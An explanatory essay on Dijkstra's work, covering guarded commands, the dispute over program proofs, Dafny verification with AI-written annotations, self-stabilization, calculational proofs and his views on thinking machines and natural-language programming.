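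Dijkstra calculated these guards from the wanted result, which is that m equals x or y and is at least as large as both. The obvious way to make m equal one of them is the assignment m := x. Replacing m with x in the wanted result leaves only x ≥ y, so that becomes the guard. This command alone would fail whenever x is smaller than y, so he added m := y, whose guard is y ≥ x by the same calculation. At least one of the two guards is now always true, and the program is finished and proved correct.

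When x equals y, both guards are true and the program may take either branch. Dijkstra called this freedom nondeterminacy. An ordinary if-then-else forces the programmer to assign the case x = y to one branch, although it makes no difference which. Sometimes the choice can even change the answer. Another program in the paper finds the place of the largest value in a list, and for the list 3, 9, 9 it may return either the second place or the third. Computer scientists now call such choice demonic, because the program must be correct even if a malicious demon makes the choices. With angelic choice, which Floyd had used for search problems, at least one series of choices must succeed.

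The interrupt had once frightened Dijkstra because it made a machine unpredictable, and he also had to overcome "considerable mental resistance" to nondeterministic programs. On the hardware he was used to, a program that behaved differently on two runs usually meant the machine was broken. But he thought he could never have found the calculus if he had insisted on deterministic programs.

For repetition he wrote do and od in place of if and fi. The program keeps choosing a command whose guard is true and stops when none is. His main example was Euclid's ancient method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, the largest number that divides both:

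```
do x > y → x := x − y
▯  y > x → y := y − x
od
```

| x | y | x + y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 18 | 30 |
| 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 |

The invariant, the statement that stays true throughout, is that x and y are positive and have the same greatest common divisor as the original numbers. Subtracting one from the other preserves it, because any number that divides both x and y also divides their difference. When the loop stops, x equals y, and the greatest common divisor of 6 and 6 is 6. The loop must stop because x + y is a positive whole number and every subtraction lowers it by at least 1.

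Here too, Dijkstra calculated the guards. He first chose the invariant and the shrinking quantity x + y. Subtracting y from x keeps x positive only if x > y, so that is the guard. A loop with this command alone would stop at once on x = 12, y = 18, so he added a second command that subtracts x from y when y > x.

The idea grew out of his work on operating systems. He had noticed that Euclid's method could be seen as two processes, one subtracting from x and the other from y, that must wait for each other to keep both numbers positive. A state in which no guard is true, which would be a deadlock in an operating system, means that a sequential program has finished.

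### A Discipline of Programming

Dijkstra's book *A Discipline of Programming* (1976) applied this method to a series of problems. The programmer states the desired result, chooses an invariant and a quantity that must decrease, and calculates the commands and guards from them, finishing the program and its proof together. In the earlier "Notes on Structured Programming", he had argued in ordinary prose that his programs were correct.

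He did not think the method was mechanical. Finding an invariant took what he called "invention". In the 1975 paper he said that the calculus "just gives us another handle" and that he was not suggesting everyone develop all programs this way. The method did not protect him from mistakes either, and in the year the book came out he wrote a manuscript called "A bug in my book!".

In 2020 Apt wrote that Dijkstra and a group of researchers had used the method to derive various programs, usually small ones, but that it "never really caught on". In his earlier portrait he had credited it with a huge impact. The later judgement seems right about working programmers, but the ideas behind the method did spread. Hoare built guarded commands into CSP, his influential language for programs that communicate with one another, and weakest preconditions became part of program verification.

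### The dispute over proofs

The American computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the best-known attack on program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians need more than a proof to believe a theorem. In their view, confidence grows as colleagues read the proof, referees check it, and others restate, generalize and use the result. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture was accepted for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw.

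Proofs of programs would never get such treatment, in their view, because they are too long and dull for anyone to want to read. Real systems also have enormous specifications that keep changing. The French railways' payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 rates of pay. A change to one line could mean starting the proof again. And since people's requirements are informal, no formal proof can show that a specification expresses what they need.

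De Millo and colleagues had presented a shorter version at a conference in January 1977, and Dijkstra answered that version the same year in EWD638, *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He called their paper "a very ugly paper". Its hypothetical example was a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof, and he dismissed the implied 66 lines of proof per line of program as a caricature. Researchers did exchange and criticize proofs of programs, he wrote, and a good formal proof was the most concise way to convey an argument. He also wondered whether the paper's venom was connected to its authors' involvement with APL, a programming language not used in verification work.

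His answer does meet the claim that nobody reads such proofs, at least for short programs. The 1979 version contains no objection to proofs of small algorithms. He also rebutted an argument from logic, that some simple statements have impossibly long proofs, by pointing out that nobody had shown that programs need such statements. But he gave no example of a large system with a proof, and he did not explain how to keep a proof up to date while a program changes. He answered the complaint that real programs are messy by saying that "real world" problems are those that remain when people refuse to apply the solutions, but this doesn't help anyone whose program must handle 3,000 rates of pay.

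Most practitioners who wrote to the journal in 1979 were delighted with the attack. Leslie Lamport, an American computer scientist who had worked with Dijkstra, took a middle position. In a later note on his own *Letter to the Editor*, he wrote that the critics had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions, because they compared sensible engineering with the most naive view of verification. He added that quite a few people did hold that view.

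### Program verification today

In 1979 the critics could still point out that nobody had verified a working system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took roughly 200,000 lines, or 23 per line of code, so the figure of 66 was less of an exaggeration than Dijkstra thought.

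The critics were also too pessimistic about automation. Dafny, a programming language with a widely used verifier, lets programmers write the specification next to the code. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) explains that Dafny translates both into an intermediate language called Boogie, turns the conditions that need proof into logical formulas, and passes these to an automatic prover. Boogie obtains the formulas by calculating weakest preconditions, in a form adapted to programs with jumps.

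Dafny has to prove nearly the same things about a loop that Dijkstra required in 1975. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The loop's invariant is that after i steps the sum s equals i(i + 1)/2. Dafny must show that this is true at the start, that each repetition preserves it, and that it gives the wanted result when the loop ends. The programmer can also state the shrinking quantity that proves the loop will stop. If the prover succeeds, nobody has to read the proof, so the dullness of program proofs matters much less than the critics expected.

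The programmer still has to supply the invariant, which Dijkstra said needed invention, and researchers are now trying to get AI to do this. *AxDafny* (2026) has a language model write the program and, as a separate task, the invariants and other annotations the proof needs. When verification fails, Dafny reports where, and the model can use the report to try again. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tests models on classical algorithms in Dafny and two other systems. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof Generation by LLM Agents* (2026), an AI agent writes a small software component and Dafny has 120 seconds to verify it. The evaluator then compiles the component and runs it on fixed examples.

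Dijkstra would probably have liked the proofs better than the way the model produces them. He wanted programmers to work from the proof to the program, whereas a model that revises its work until the verifier accepts it is doing something closer to debugging.

Specifications remain a problem. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* notes that the annotations may take more lines than the code, even for a method that evaluates a quadratic function. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) aims to have language models write the specifications as well. This revives a 1979 objection by De Millo and colleagues, who argued that proving a program agrees with its specification is worth something only if the two have independent origins. If one model writes both, the same misunderstanding can appear in each, and the verifier will not detect it.

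Dijkstra succeeded in developing a mathematical theory of programs, but he did not persuade programmers to work as mathematicians. Machines now do most of the calculating.

### Self-stabilization

In the summer of 1973 Dijkstra also asked whether a network of machines with no central control could recover from a fault by itself. In a healthy network, for instance, exactly one machine at a time may act, but each machine sees only its neighbours and cannot tell whether the whole network is healthy. *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (1973) announced systems that reach a healthy state in a finite number of steps, wherever they start. In one, the machines form a ring, and each compares its number with its left neighbour's. An ordinary machine may act if the two numbers differ, and it then copies its neighbour's. One special machine may act if they are equal, and it then adds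 1 to its own, returning to 0 after the highest number. Suppose a fault leaves three machines, the special one first, with the numbers 0, 1, 2. The second and third may now both act, which is wrong. If the second copies the 0, only the third may act next, and if the third copies the 1 first, only the second may. In either case, exactly one machine may act at each step from then on.

The two-page journal version, *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, appeared in 1974, and hardly anyone noticed it until Lamport praised it in a lecture. Apt dates the praise to 1983, when Lamport spoke, and Dijkstra dates it to 1984, when the transcript, *Solved Problems, Unsolved Problems and Non-Problems in Concurrency*, came out. Self-stabilization now has its own conferences, and in 2002 the paper won an award that has since been renamed after Dijkstra.

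### The EWD manuscripts

Dijkstra wrote the first of his numbered EWD manuscripts in 1959 and the last, number 1318, in April 2002. They total more than 7,700 pages. He photocopied each one himself and mailed about 20 copies to colleagues, who often made more copies. He typed the early ones, at first in Dutch, and from 1979 wrote most of them by hand with a fountain pen. The University of Texas at Austin keeps them in an online archive, though some from before 1968 are lost.

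The archive's list, *The EWDs*, includes proofs, trip reports, open letters, book reviews and talks to students. Some are drafts. Five documents from between 1975 and 1977 dealt with a way of reclaiming unused memory while a program keeps running. Dijkstra and four colleagues published the method in 1978.

Others could hardly have appeared in a scientific journal. *Mathematics Inc., a private letter from its Chairman* (1975) is a satire of the software industry, written as a letter from the head of a company that sells theorems. Its unsold theorems fill nearly two floors. In a panic about a competitor, the company has released its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The marketing manager had advised against this because he thought the proof needed too much maintenance. Trouble reports are now arriving in large numbers, and the company has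 moved its fifty most productive mathematicians to customer support. It has also gone back to measuring productivity by lines of proof per week.

By mailing his work, Dijkstra could send out an idea as soon as he had written it down, at whatever length suited it, and no referee could make him tone it down. "Notes on Structured Programming" became famous this way. But he sent only a small fraction of his manuscripts to refereed journals, and Apt thinks this is why many of his results are little known. A referee might also have made him read and cite more. *A Discipline of Programming* has no bibliography, for which he offered "neither explanation nor apology", and some colleagues resented having their work ignored. Still, publishing in a journal did not guarantee readers, as the self-stabilization paper shows.

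By the early 1980s Dijkstra was losing his audience at Burroughs. In *From my Life* he wrote that under Michael Blumenthal the company had turned from an enlightened computer manufacturer into a financial organization, and that the people he knew there were the first to leave. His own interests had moved from programming to mathematical reasoning in general. The University of Texas offered him a chair, and in the summer of 1984 he and Ria moved to Austin.

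## What did he teach in Austin, and what did he think of thinking machines?

In Austin, Dijkstra taught people to write proofs and told them not to speak of computers as thinking, knowing or wanting anything. He did both because he was convinced that we should reason about the symbols on the page without picturing a machine at work.

### From programs to proofs

Besides the changes at Burroughs, Apt cites the weak support for computer science at Eindhoven as a reason for the move. Dijkstra's turn to mathematical reasoning grew out of his work on weakest preconditions. He had invented them without the mathematics to understand them fully, and in his farewell lecture, *Under the spell of Leibniz's Dream* (2000), he admitted that he had published a paper with a major blunder. While supplying the missing mathematics, he and Carel Scholten developed a style of proof that was useful far beyond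 programs. Eventually he saw no meaningful difference between designing a program and designing a proof.

He had been visiting Austin since the late 1970s, because Burroughs had a research centre there. The department's vote to offer him its most prestigious chair was not unanimous. In *Edsger W. Dijkstra: a Commemoration*, Mani Chandy, then the department's chairman, recalls that colleagues worried about Dijkstra's bluntness, and mentions his open scepticism about artificial intelligence. J Moore, who built theorem-proving programs, telephoned Eindhoven to warn him about the vote. Dijkstra replied that he was used to controversy.

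His course had little to do with computers. Apt, who attended it for a semester, remembers Dijkstra proving simple mathematical results without notes and writing comments on the homework that were sometimes longer than the homework. J. R. Rao, then a doctoral student, recalls that in the first class Dijkstra had everyone write out the alphabet and the digits and check whether a reader could tell the letter O from a zero. He also told students to imagine a blind man in the audience, so that they would explain things without using their hands.

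Dijkstra gave his final examinations orally, which took him a whole week. Each lasted several hours, in his office or at his home, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *In Memoriam Edsger Wybe Dijkstra* (2003). Rajeev Joshi's began with coffee, after which Joshi derived two well-known theorems with a few nudges. One was that if p is prime, n^p − n is divisible by p for every positive whole number n.

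His proof starts with the n^p strings of p letters that can be written with an alphabet of n letters. Moving the last letter of a string to the front p times restores the original string. The strings therefore form cycles, and the length of each cycle divides p. Since p is prime, that length is either 1 or p. Only the n strings that repeat a single letter form cycles of length 1, so the other n^p − n strings must divide evenly into groups of p. With two letters and p = 3, for example, 000 and 111 stay as they are, and the other six strings form two cycles of three.

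Afterwards Dijkstra offered the student a beer, if the law allowed it, and a signed copy of a photograph he had taken at the start of the semester.

### Calculational proofs

In a calculational proof, every line is a formula, and the reason it equals the next one appears between them in braces. Niklaus Wirth recalls a small example in the *Commemoration*. One of two bottles contains a treasure. Bottle A is inscribed "The treasure is not in here", and bottle B is inscribed "Only one of the inscriptions is true". We assume each inscription is either true or false.

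Let A and B stand for the truth of the two inscriptions, and ¬A for "not A". Exactly one inscription is true when ¬A equals B. Since that is what inscription B states, B must have the same truth value as ¬A = B:

```
   B = (¬A = B)
=    { we may reorder and regroup a chain of equalities }
   ¬A = (B = B)
=    { B = B is true }
   ¬A
```

So inscription A is false, and the treasure is in bottle A. We can regroup the terms because a chain of equalities between truth values is true exactly when an even number of its terms are false, whatever their order. We never have to suppose that an inscription is true and see what follows. Wirth thought the example elegant but hardly convincing, since there were only two cases to try. The method is useful when there are too many cases to try one by one.

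Dijkstra preferred such equalities to statements of the form "if P, then Q". In a 1985 lecture on anthropomorphism in science (EWD936), which Apt describes, he suggested that mathematicians favoured "if … then" because they associated it with cause and effect. The theorem of Pythagoras usually has that form. If the angle γ opposite side c is a right angle, then a² + b² = c². Because the angles of a triangle add up to 180°, γ is a right angle exactly when α + β = γ. In 1986 Dijkstra turned this into a statement about all triangles:

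sign(a² + b² − c²) = sign(α + β − γ)

For a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, both expressions are zero. With sides 4, 5 and 6, the left expression is 16 + 25 − 36 = 5, so γ must be smaller than the sum of the other two angles. With sides 2, 3 and 4, it is 4 + 9 − 16 = −3, so γ must be larger than that sum.

Apt writes that apparently nobody had thought of this before, but only the wording can be new. The result follows directly from the law of cosines, a² + b² − c² = 2ab cos γ, and Euclid had already treated obtuse and acute angles in separate theorems. But Dijkstra's version covers every case in one line without trigonometry, and he thought schools should teach it instead of the Pythagorean theorem.

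His 1990 book with Scholten, *Predicate Calculus and Program Semantics*, set out the method in full. It had no references, and its short history of logic went from Leibniz to Boole and then to Dijkstra and Scholten themselves. The logician Egon Börger wrote a long, harshly critical review. He objected to the history and argued that the approach was neither new nor better than existing ones. Dijkstra replied in a later manuscript that he had "never felt obliged to placate the logicians", and that if they were angry because he did not play by their rules, he would politely shrug.

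Börger was right about the missing logicians. It is less clear whether the method had advantages. Vladimir Lifschitz, a logician at Austin, was so impressed by Dijkstra's proofs that he asked whether calculation could replace the usual method of proof in classical logic, in which one makes assumptions and later discharges them. In 2002 he published a proof that it always can. Still, Apt reports that the notation did not spread much beyond Dijkstra's colleagues.

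### Teaching programming without computers

In December 1988 Dijkstra wrote *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, a talk he gave at a conference the following February. *Teaching Computing Science* (Denning, 1989), in *Communications of the ACM*, printed the talk with replies from seven colleagues.

Dijkstra argued that computers were so unlike earlier devices that comparisons with familiar things only mislead. One difference is scale, since programmers have to deal with computing times from a microsecond to half an hour, a ratio of more than a billion. Another is that small changes can have large effects. Changing one bit of a program can change everything it does, whereas pressing a pencil a little harder only makes the line slightly thicker.

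Dijkstra proposed a first-year course in which students would learn logic as a set of rules for manipulating formulas, with "true" and "false" renamed "black" and "white" so that intuition could not interfere. They would also learn a small programming language defined entirely by rules of proof. Their main task would be to prove that each program met its specification. The university would make sure no computer on campus could run the language, so that students would not be tempted to test their programs.

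Dijkstra wanted students to reason from a program's text about all its possible computations at once, and he used a puzzle to explain why. Two opposite corners are removed from a board of 8 by 8 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the remaining 62? We could try every arrangement, but it is easier to colour the squares like a chessboard. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but the removed corners have the same colour, so the remaining black and white squares are unequal in number and the dominoes cannot cover them. This proof rules out every arrangement without our having to examine any of them. Programs call for the same kind of reasoning because they permit more computations than anyone could follow.

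Dijkstra answered some objections in advance, including that the material was too hard for first-year students. He said that hundreds of them had taken such a course every year since the early 1980s. This shows that the course can be taught, but he gave no evidence that its students became better programmers.

The software engineer David Parnas agreed that programmers needed more mathematics, but said that no branch of engineering treats proof and testing as alternatives. Proofs contain mistakes, and only a test can reveal whether a real machine behaves as the axioms assume. William Scherlis thought the greater difficulty was turning a practical problem into formulas, and suggested proving small theorems about large systems. Maarten van Emden liked the course but doubted that the symbols would mean anything to students who had never seen a program fail. He added that people often do not know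 what they want from a complex system until they have run a first version, so even a correct program must be run to find the errors in its specification.

Apt calls Dijkstra's printed answers polite but unapologetic, and judges that most of the respondents opposed him. Parnas and van Emden seem to have the stronger argument. Dijkstra had shown that testing cannot replace proof, but they pointed out that a program still needs testing after it has been proved correct.

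### Can submarines swim?

Dijkstra's most famous remark about thinking machines takes up half a sentence in *The threats to computing science*, a keynote address he gave in Austin in November 1984. His subject was why computing research differed so much from country to country. He thought the young field had been unsure what it was about and had given in to local demands. He blamed its founders for some of the confusion, saying that John von Neumann had drawn wild analogies between computers and brains, and that Alan Turing had looked for criteria to settle whether machines can think, a question Dijkstra called "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim".

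This was hard on Turing, who in 1950 had himself called the question too meaningless to deserve discussion and proposed a conversation test instead. Dijkstra did not explain the comparison in the address, but he returned to it in EWD1056, which van Tuyl (2012) translated into English as *How unimportant it is whether submarines can swim*. The natural reading is that submarines travel under water very well, and whether we call this swimming is a question about the word. On that reading, Dijkstra was not claiming any limit on what machines can do.

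His objection to the language itself was more serious. In the 1988 talk he proposed fining anyone who spoke of programs as if they were people, from 25 cents for undergraduates to five dollars for faculty. He argued that because people exist and act in time, saying that a program "wants" or "knows" something leads us to imagine what it does next. We then follow one computation after another and lose sight of the program text that defines them all. He told Frana in 2001 that such words make it practically impossible to argue about a program independently of its execution.

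He also told Frana that Europeans distinguish more sharply between man and machine than Americans do, and mentioned that Freud had never been as popular in Europe. This is weak evidence, and the two men he had blamed in 1984 were both Europeans, born in Budapest and London. He had not always kept to the rule himself. In the mid-1960s he devised a problem about five people at a round table who each need two forks to eat and must share them with their neighbours. Hoare later named it the Dining Philosophers, and it became a standard way to teach deadlock.

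Dijkstra disliked artificial intelligence as a research programme, but none of this was a prediction about what machines would be able to do. In the 1988 talk he explained the field's popularity by saying that a computer is less frightening when it imitates something familiar, and he called trying to mimic the human mind "rather silly". He said he would rather use machines to mimic something better, and he hoped that symbolic calculation would become an alternative to human reasoning and possibly surpass it.

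Neither text discusses whether a machine could be conscious, or machines that learn from examples. Learning machines are difficult to handle with his method, which needs a program text and a statement of what the program should achieve. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and almost everything the model does depends on billions of numbers set by training. Nobody can yet determine the model's behaviour by reading those numbers, and nobody has a full specification to compare that behaviour with.

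The best objection to Dijkstra is that talk of goals and beliefs can help us predict what a system will do. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in 1979 that ascribing beliefs to a machine is legitimate, and most useful when we know little about how it works inside. Dijkstra could have answered that even a good prediction, unlike a proof, may fail in the rare case that worried him most. That seems right, but it only shows that describing machines with and without such terms serves different purposes.

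His claim that such words force us to picture a running program is also too strong. In 1985 Chandy and Jayadev Misra showed him their paper "How processes learn". By their definition, a process knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible history of the system that looks the same to that process as the actual one. This is a precise statement about all computations at once, which is the kind he wanted. Misra recalls that Dijkstra loved the paper but asked them to replace "learn" with a neutral word, which they declined to do for marketing reasons.

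### Programming in plain English

Dijkstra was equally opposed to programming in ordinary language. In the 1984 address he compared the idea to the alchemists' search for an elixir. He said the designers of COBOL, a business language that resembles English, had hoped to make programmers unnecessary, yet fifteen years later 80 percent of the world's programmers were using it. He thought the newer schemes were attractive because their vagueness made precision impossible, which relieved people of the duty to be precise.

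He had argued more fully against programming in ordinary language in the late 1970s, in EWD667, "On the foolishness of 'natural language programming'". He considered formal notation a privilege, though many people regard it as a burden, because a few simple rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that is very hard to avoid in ordinary language. He suspected that machines programmed in Dutch or English would be as difficult to build as to use.

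He was wrong about the use. AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, largely from instructions in ordinary language, and people who have never learned a programming language can use them to make working programs. In the 1988 talk he called "automatic programming" a contradiction in terms, but only because he used "programming" to mean the part of the work that people do, which would include instructing a model.

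His point about precision still holds. Suppose someone asks a model for a program that lists customers by age, but doesn't say what to do with customers whose date of birth is missing. The model's program will still handle them in some definite way, because it is written in a formal language, and the user may never notice how. Often this does no harm, since the user can look at the list and ask for a change, much as van Emden recommended. It is more dangerous when the overlooked case is rare and nobody notices it until it causes a problem.

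### Doubtful quotations

Dijkstra's remarks about languages circulate in several versions, partly because he repeated himself. In 1975 he said that teaching COBOL should be a criminal offence, and in 1984 he said the same of BASIC, a language for beginners.

It is less certain that Dijkstra said computer science is no more about computers than astronomy is about telescopes. Apt lists the saying among Dijkstra's maxims but gives no source. In the *Commemoration*, Hoare recalls that Dijkstra objected to the name "computer science" and compared it to calling astronomy "telescope science". So the comparison seems to be his, though the popular wording may not be.

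### Last years

Dijkstra retired from teaching in November 1999. Early in 2002 he learned that he had incurable cancer, and he and Ria went back to their house in Nuenen, where he died on 6 August.
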